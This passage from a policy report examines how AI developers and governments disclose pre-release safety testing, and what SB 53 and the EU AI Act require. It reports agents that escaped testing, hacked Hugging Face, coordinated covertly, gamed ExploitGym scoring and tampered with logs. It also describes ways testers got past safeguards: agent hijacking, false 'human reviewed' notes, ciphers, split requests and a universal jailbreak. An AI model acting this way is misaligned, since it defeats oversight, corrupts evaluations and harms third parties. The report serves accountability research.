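Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, expects the problem to get worse. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Such a law in Britain could not force the US government to let a model leave the country. But if it barred the sale of untested models, a model withheld from British testers could not be sold in Britain either, and customers would notice its absence without a leak.

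## What developers disclose about government testing

A developer knows most of what CAISI and UK AISI leave out of their announcements, including when it handed over a model, which safeguards were off, what the testers reported and what its engineers then changed. Developers disclose some of this in the safety reports they issue with new models, and sometimes in blog posts. In October 2026, Anthropic also described its dealings with the US government to investors, who can sue if a company misleads them.

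### System cards

A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It covers the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran before release and the safeguards it added. The developer writes the card and usually decides how much to say about outside testers.

Some disclosures show only that a company takes part in government testing. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists UK AISI, CAISI and the evaluator METR among the organisations that have done "additional testing and evaluation" of its models. That sentence gives no model, date or result, so it would still be true if CAISI had tested one model in 2024 and none since.

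OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is more specific about results but vague about who did the testing. OpenAI reported that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It based this claim on offline tests and on "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The external testers could be a government institute, a contractor or outside researchers. "Remediation" implies that the testers found problems that OpenAI then fixed, but the passage doesn't say how many.

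UK AISI's report on the same model describes unsanctioned attacks and gives a very different impression. Both reports can be right, because OpenAI measured how well Astra resists people who try to misuse it, while UK AISI measured what Astra does when nobody asks for an attack. Someone who read only OpenAI's claim about jailbreaks could easily conclude that Astra was generally safer than its predecessors.

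The table combines the companies' disclosures with what governments and the press have reported. "Not established" means that the question is open, not that no test took place or that nothing changed.

| Developer and model | Government tester | Access | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | UK AISI before release; CAISI by June 30 | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic | New classifier, after release |
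| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 (September) | Reportedly American bodies; not UK AISI | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September) | UK AISI before release; US government review | UK AISI had the filters off | More unsanctioned attacks than two earlier models | Not established |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | UK AISI before release | Cyber safeguards disabled | Broke into a simulated network with no planned way in | Not established |
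| Google DeepMind: Gemini 4 Argon (October) | UK AISI, timing unclear | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI: no model named | CAISI agreement (May 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta: no model named | Not among the five companies with announced CAISI agreements | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The most detailed findings in the table, on the two Astra models, come from UK AISI rather than from OpenAI. The Google and xAI rows are based on government announcements. The Meta row has the least information, but this is weak evidence about what Meta does in private, because a company can let officials test a model without a standing agreement.

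The time testers had is also hard to compare. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that is a 2025 model, and the figure may not be typical of what the institute gets now.

Changes are even harder to trace to a government test. In its card for Astra, OpenAI lists several new protections: it isolates the model more strictly, encrypts saved copies, monitors everything the model does (including its written reasoning), and blocks internal use until the model has passed an alignment evaluation. But OpenAI's own agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, which would have been reason enough for these measures. To credit UK AISI with any of them, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI had already planned when the institute's results arrived.

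Fable 5 is the exception, because its users can see part of the change. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anyone can confirm that requests are blocked, and with repeated attempts a user could collect examples of harmless ones that were. Outsiders still rely mostly on Anthropic's account of the government's part in designing the classifier.

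Cards also record a developer's judgement as of a particular date. In the card for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". That month, Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, tried to attack real people during a UK AISI test. Anyone who relied on the card would have missed this incident, which is the evidence that most complicates Anthropic's judgement. The two don't strictly conflict, since a model can behave badly in one test and still pose little risk overall with its safeguards on.

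The Opus 5 card also suggests why the omission of government testing is more informative for some models than for others. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. A developer could reasonably decide that such a model needs little new outside testing, and a busy institute might agree. If the card for a company's most capable model omits government testing, that deserves more attention.

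Readers can rarely check a card's details. After releasing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected its description of a test called BenchCAD, which included a grading change that the company had not yet made when it ran the published tests. Anthropic deserves some credit for the correction, but hardly anyone outside the company could have found the mistake. An error in a card's account of a government test would be nearly as hard to find, because only the company and the testers would know about it.

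Researchers can still compare system cards with one another. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards were, without testing the models. Such a comparison can show that a company has stopped mentioning a tester, but not whether the testing has stopped.

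### The posts of September 2025

Two blog posts from September 2025 show how much more developers can disclose. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user. CAISI staff had early access to the product, which helped them understand how it worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, an attacker could use to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

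OpenAI's engineers at first thought the software flaws were useless because other protections would block an attack. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with "agent hijacking", in which text that an AI agent reads while working makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

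Attackers can usually try more than once, so a 50% success rate per attempt understates their overall chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. The repair time is reassuring, but it excludes any time before CAISI reported the flaws. People were already using the product, so this testing success came after release.

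From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by attacking them. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the internal policies that the safeguards enforced, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that testers could attack the others separately. The institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its engineering, policy enforcement and classifier training in response.

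Anthropic's post, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, covers tests of the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers got past an early version by inserting false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the conversation. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. Their most serious finding was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of only blocking that method. Anthropic described a wider range of attacks than OpenAI did, but gave no success rates or repair times.

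The companies' posts cover who took part in the testing, what access they had, what they found and what effect it had. UK AISI's own published account of the work supports the companies' description of its role but doesn't confirm every figure. Much of what the White House now treats as too sensitive to discuss has a harmless equivalent in the posts. Readers learn that a government tester broke a safeguard, roughly how, and how quickly the company responded, but they can't use that information to break into ChatGPT Agent today.

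The companies could publish this much detail because they had already fixed the flaws. Even so, the attack methods may work on other products. A cipher that no longer gets past Anthropic's classifiers might still get past a competitor's, which is a reason to withhold the exact prompts but not the result.

The posts are biased toward findings that reflect well on both the company and the government, such as a flaw that took one day to fix. They are less likely to mention a flaw that the company disputed, or left open because a repair would cost too much. Outsiders can therefore use the posts as examples of what testers can achieve, but not to estimate how often testers' findings lead to repairs.

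### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares. The prospectus is part of a Form S-1, which US companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before such a sale. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks to investors. SpaceX used 38 pages for the same purpose.

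The law makes these pages stronger evidence than a blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the filing misstated an important fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly, so lawyers for several parties have a reason to check each sentence. A misleading blog post can also lead to a lawsuit or an investigation, but investors who sue for fraud over one must usually prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

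The filing confirms the outline of the June restrictions, including Anthropic's decision to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The company also warned that similar actions could happen again, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report in Mint based on a copy of the prospectus. Anthropic's June 30 post did not mention that possibility. The risk was the same in both months, but the October prospectus was for investors, who could sue over an omission.

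However, this is only a general warning that the government might act again. An investor would probably want to know which commitments Anthropic must meet to keep the controls from returning, and who decides whether it has met them. Outsiders would learn much more from those terms than from the warning.

Anthropic also disclosed the February order to federal agencies and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. It warned that it could lose customers over the dispute, although government agencies supply less than 1% of its revenue. Anthropic had won in court in August, but *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the label in a separate case in September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it.

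The tense of a warning can be informative. A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when the harm has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let part of a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, proceed because the company had warned about possible security problems without mentioning a flaw it had already found. According to *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic wrote that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" as a reason for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. "Have" is better evidence than "could" because it is a claim about what regulators have already done.

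If that claim is true, it also helps explain why developers disclose so little about government tests. A company that publishes an unflattering result may face questions that a silent competitor avoids. The claim suits Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually open, but any company that can choose what to publish has this incentive to stay silent.

Anthropic's statements about what happened in February and June deserve much more trust than anything it says about the future. Companies have good reason to list anything that might go wrong in their risk warnings, because an investor can't easily complain later about a danger the company described. So the warning that export controls might return doesn't show that Anthropic expects them to.

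The bigger limitation is that the law protects investors, whose concerns differ from those of people who want to check on a government. A fact is "material", meaning important enough to disclose, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it significant. An order that takes the company's best products offline clearly qualifies. A week of CAISI testing that led to a few repairs probably doesn't, even if a member of Congress would want to know about it. If a prospectus doesn't mention a government test, that is therefore very weak evidence that none took place.

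Conversations with officials can stay private for the same reason. A company has no general duty to give investors a record of them. Amodei had dinner with President Trump before a meeting of AI executives in September, and they reportedly discussed regulation, but Lansing notes that the details never became public.

SEC Rule 171 bars classified information from documents filed with the commission. If a company leaves out classified information that it would otherwise have to include, a government agency must supply a statement for the file that the information is classified or that its status is undecided. If outsiders saw that statement, they would know that the company had withheld something, but not what it was. A company's lawyers may be able to avoid the need for a statement by describing the business risk in general terms and leaving out the classified reason for it.

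Careful wording can also make a true statement less informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. He observed that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. For instance, Anthropic wrote that people within the company and elsewhere had raised concerns, which is easier to defend in court than a statement of what its leaders believe. A similar sentence about "engagement with government evaluators" could be accurate without telling investors what the evaluators had found.

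### Indexes of transparency and commitments

Several groups score AI companies, and comparing scores is easier than reading hundreds of pages of cards and filings. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, lists 100 kinds of information and gives a company one point for each kind it discloses. In the December 2025 edition, the average score for 13 companies was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

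Those scores are a poor guide to government access. IBM scored higher than xAI, but by May 2026 xAI had an agreement to let CAISI test its models, and IBM was not among the five companies with announced agreements. The index measures whether a company publishes information about matters such as training data and how people use its models, and IBM may well deserve its score for that.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers a wider range of conduct. For the Winter 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on eight companies across 35 indicators, and a panel of experts used it to assign letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI and Meta were in the D range. The overall grade combines outside safety testing before release with many other subjects, so readers can't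 use it to determine how much access a government had.

The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a survey, which can reveal facts they have not published. In its answers, Anthropic indicated that it had an unpublished whistleblowing policy and said it expected to share more soon (Future of Life Institute, 2025). An index based only on published documents could have listed Anthropic as having no policy. The survey avoids that mistake, but its accuracy depends on the company's honesty, and a wrong answer carries much less legal risk than a false statement in a prospectus.

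Scores for how well companies keep their promises have the same weakness. In *Do AI companies make good on voluntary commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers could judge only what companies had disclosed, so a zero could mean poor security or good security that the company had not disclosed. A company might think it safer to say little about how it protects its weights.

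Suppose one developer gives CAISI an unrestricted model for a month, fixes everything the testers find and publishes nothing, while another gives CAISI the public version for two days and publishes a detailed account of the testing. An index based on disclosure would rank the second developer higher, although the first helped the government far more. It would also give the first developer a reason to publish, which is probably the main purpose of such indexes.

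Neither CAISI nor UK AISI publishes a register of its tests, so anyone compiling an index of cooperation would depend on the companies for most of the evidence. The index could measure cooperation better if it also drew on the testers' records.

### Invited investigators

Developers can instead let outsiders examine private records and publish their own findings. OpenAI did this after the July 2026 incident in which agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published its findings on August 26, and two research organisations released a separate report the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

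The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. In less than four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked on every task in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. These findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the company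 did not control the conclusions.

OpenAI did set important limits. According to Greenblatt, it defined the incident as lasting seven days, from July 7 to 13. The web version of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a period of eighteen days, from June 26 to July 13. Perhaps the investigators looked at earlier activity for background, while OpenAI's definition covered only the hack and the days around it. The difference matters because, if agents had begun to cooperate before July 7, a reader would want to know whether the investigators could search for the first signs of it.

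OpenAI could also redact the report, so METR included a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is useful because readers usually can't tell whether redacted text matters, and here three people who had seen it gave their opinion. But that opinion covers only the investigators' own conclusions, and the redacted material could still matter for a question they did not study.

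The work also lasted only six days. Even if all three investigators were present every day, they had 18 working days between them, or one for every 67 agents. They could not have read everything the agents wrote in that time, so they must have relied on samples, searches or summaries. These methods are good at finding common behaviour but can easily miss something that only a few agents did.

METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to search a model's training data with AI classifiers to find out how often similar incidents happened during training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also suggests removing parts of the data and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Incident logs can establish what the agents did, but investigators may need the training data to learn why they did it.

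The two reports from August 26 are not fully independent of each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the work by METR and Redwood informed the company's analysis. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Where OpenAI and the investigators agree about the agents' behaviour, they may therefore be relying on the same reading of the same logs. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if Hugging Face, for example, had reached the same conclusion from its own records.

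OpenAI's report also points to a gap in pre-deployment testing. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Under the unpublished US framework, developers reportedly submit models that are nearly ready for release, so a developer could comply without ever submitting such a prototype. In this case, the outsiders OpenAI invited in could study a model that a government reviewer might never have seen.

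The same method could help verify cooperation with governments. A developer could let investigators read its correspondence with CAISI about one model. The investigators could then publish the date of the handover, which safeguards were off, how many problems were found and how many were repaired. A redaction statement would protect trade secrets reasonably well. Classified findings would be harder, since investigators would need clearances and the government's permission to publish anything. CAISI might also object to outsiders reading its reports, even unclassified ones.

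Another weakness is that outside reviews may begin only after an incident becomes public. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to study an incident that the public already knew about, but developers face no similar pressure to invite review of a government test that nobody has heard of. Anthropic plans to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. If their terms let them see requests from officials and report on them publicly, they could notice a secret test or an unannounced delay as it happened, without waiting for an invitation.

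## California and the European Union: required reports with restricted readers

METR and Redwood Research could study OpenAI's records only because the company gave them access. By contrast, California and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report on those models' dangers, and officials can penalise a company that doesn't. Outsiders know that certain reports should exist, but only officials receive the most informative ones.

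### What developers must publish in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The company must follow its framework. If it makes a material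 change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see which promises it weakened.

With each new model, the company must publish a report, which can be part of its system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". This last requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring disclosure of government testing. The law does not define "third-party evaluators", but CAISI and UK AISI seem to qualify. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A statement as vague as "Several outside organisations tested the model" might therefore be enough.

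Even a vague duty to disclose reviews makes a developer's silence better evidence that none took place, because developers will probably leave out fewer of the reviews that did. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that falsely claimed a government had tested its model could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

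The federal government may be able to override this duty. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If one of CAISI's unpublished agreements forbids a developer to mention a test, the developer might lawfully leave it out. It is unclear whether the memoranda of understanding that Anthropic and OpenAI have with CAISI count as contracts.

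### Redactions that need a reason

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

A reader might learn, for example, that a company had cut two paragraphs about a biological weapons test, citing public safety. The missing result would be a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders know it exists but not what it is, and the state's Attorney General would know what to ask for. The rule resembles the Vaughn index that the White House had to produce in the framework lawsuit, but the company writes the description and no judge routinely checks it. A company can also cite national security on its own judgement, even if no official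 has classified the information.

Critics of such rules worry that companies will redact too much. The best safeguard is the requirement to keep the unredacted original for five years, because an investigator who obtains it can see whether the company hid a danger or an embarrassment. But this deters a company only if it expects someone to look, and it doesn't help if the original says too little. SB 53 asks for summaries, so a developer can leave out an awkward result without redacting anything, and then it has no redaction to justify.

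### What California officials receive

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could cover prototypes that never get a public report, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. SB 53 counts the following as critical safety incidents:

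- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the California Public Records Act, so the public can't get them through a records request. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

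Even a bare total would be useful. If the state counted five incidents and the press had reported two, outsiders would know that three had not been made public. A total of zero would not rule out serious harm, since a model can do a great deal of damage to computer systems in ways that meet none of the definitions.

### The European reports

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these developers must address, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), Article 55 also requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces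 these rules.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details and gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, with its risk assessment and test results. They publish summaries of these documents only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

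Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta signed none of it and still has to obey the Act, but outsiders know less about what its reports should contain.

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act restricts who can read the reports. It requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. *Recital 167* also covers national security interests and classified information. The Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it, so an American or British official might one day read a report that European citizens can't.

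The Act also excludes AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model on general sale remains covered even if an army also uses it, but a system built only for an intelligence agency is exempt. The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research either, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The AI Office could therefore know a great deal about the public version of a model without knowing anything about what a government does with another version.

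The public gets a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model, and whatever companies and the Commission choose to publish. The training summary is almost useless for learning about government testing.

### One incident in both systems

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a developer discovers that agents running on its newest public model have escaped its control and broken into a Lyon hospital's network. Equipment has failed, a patient is hurt, and the agents are still active. The developer is large, sells the model in California and France, and has signed the European code.

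Under the code, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. If the developer resolves this one on May 1, the reports would go out as follows:

| Date | Who is told | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
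| By March 2 | Police or another suitable authority | That lives are in danger |
| By a date between March 3 and 16 | EU AI Office | Timeline, harm, people affected, the model's role, causes and repairs, as far as known |
| By March 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Date, short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use |
| Every four weeks until May 1 | EU AI Office | Updates |
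| By June 30 | EU AI Office | Final report |
| January 2028 | California's Legislature and governor | Anonymised information, combined with that on other incidents |

Neither system requires the developer to tell the public about this incident. If the hospital and its patients didn't disclose it either, the first public record might be a total published ten months later that includes it. California officials may pass the report to the federal government sooner, so CAISI could learn of the incident while independent researchers didn't.

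The European report would be much more useful for checking cooperation with governments. Suppose UK AISI had seen the same behaviour before release and warned the developer. The short Californian report has no required field for such a warning. A serious root-cause analysis in the European report ought to mention it, and the AI Office could then ask what the developer did in response. The public would still know only what the developer had put in its release report.

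Voluntary disclosure has sometimes given the public more detail than either law requires developers to publish, as in OpenAI's post about the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. But OpenAI chose that example, whereas a developer has to report a serious incident even if it handled the incident badly. Because reporting is mandatory, a legislator can also ask whether the report arrived on time if the press later discovers an incident.

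### Employees who report

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. This new protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not to a newspaper. Employees' reports to the state are also exempt from records requests, although the Attorney General must produce anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

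Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepared a model for CAISI and noticed that the company had sent a weaker version might not qualify. Supporters can reply that SB 53 leaves an older state whistleblower law in place for everyone else, including employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. However, that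 law covers reports of violations, and some dangers don't violate any law.

The AI Office has an anonymous inbox for people who work with AI companies, and its staff can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Ordinary citizens can use a separate complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so someone who suspects an incident report is missing can't use it. In California, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, though the state doesn't have to review the report.

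### The first enforcement

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed gaps in both systems. SB 53 did not cover it, which state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but no death or injury is known to have resulted. A lawyer might have argued that the clause on deception applied, since the agents tried to tamper with logs during a test of hacking skill. But that clause also required a judgement that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have made that judgement first.

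Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported the remark for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. His remark is good evidence of what he knew, but weaker evidence of what the AI Office knew, because a confidential report would not necessarily reach members of parliament.

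Outsiders learned more from a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI over the attack on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, but it suggests how little a count of "critical safety incidents" might capture.

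Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier in the autumn. His office says the full extent of the problem is still unknown because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that California had singled it out over something every major developer had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, and plaintiffs select the facts in a complaint to support their case.

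CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, not a claim under SB 53. Attorney General Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices.

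In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The answers could include a detailed account of testing by CAISI or UK AISI. But the Commission has not named the recipients, and outside accounts differ on the date. Mondaq gives August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24.

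### Weak enforcement and trade secrets

The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect. That may be enough to examine a few leading developers closely, but not to check every claim they make. One industry executive told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

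California has weaker tools. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, only the Attorney General can sue for them, and the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test models. In February 2026, the office still had no official reporting system and offered only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers.

A report for the Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), defends laws like SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards, and governments check them. The report accepts that California still needs to build up its ability to evaluate models and to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI, so they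 know the subject well but have a stake in it. SB 53's text alone provides much more fully for trusting companies than for checking what they disclose.

An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets in a way that can obstruct regulators, even though the Act forbids confidentiality from hindering enforcement. It proposes giving regulators access on confidential, enforceable terms. That would help the AI Office but wouldn't give the public access to the information.

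As with CAISI's test results, the main argument for keeping these reports closed is that companies will be more candid if they stay confidential. The Commission has also made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Candour is a good reason to protect details of how an attack worked, but a poor reason to hide that a company filed a report. Both systems could publish the date and general type of each incident without revealing much else.

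### Amendments and federal pre-emption

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents. These would include a model getting past another company's security and compromising that company's confidential information, as happened to Hugging Face (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills that created a state framework for independent audits, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* The public could then rely on auditors as additional readers, but audits alone wouldn't expand the range of incidents that developers must report.

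California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered. They usually can't now, because coverage depends on how much computing power the company used.

New York and Illinois have passed related laws, and Illinois was the first state to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Technology companies prefer a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads one of their trade groups, argued at a December panel that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

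Congress could impose such a standard through pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, but had not done so by late November. President Trump has tried to displace state AI laws through executive action, including a Justice Department task force to challenge them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. On November 19, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes complete pre-emption less likely.

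Federal rules could still reduce what California learns. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, even if that standard does not require companies to report to California. If the office did so, developers could send their incident reports only to the federal government, and outsiders could no longer use the state's annual totals to learn how many incidents they had missed.

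## Phone and internet surveillance: a case where the records came out

American technology companies already publish similar totals of the secret demands for customer data they receive from the US government. These totals did not cover foreign intelligence surveillance until after June 2013, when newspapers published classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, about the agency's collection of phone and internet data. A year later, a government board with access to classified information published its own account. Outsiders had argued about this cooperation for years from hints and lawsuits, and they can now check much of what they believed against the record.

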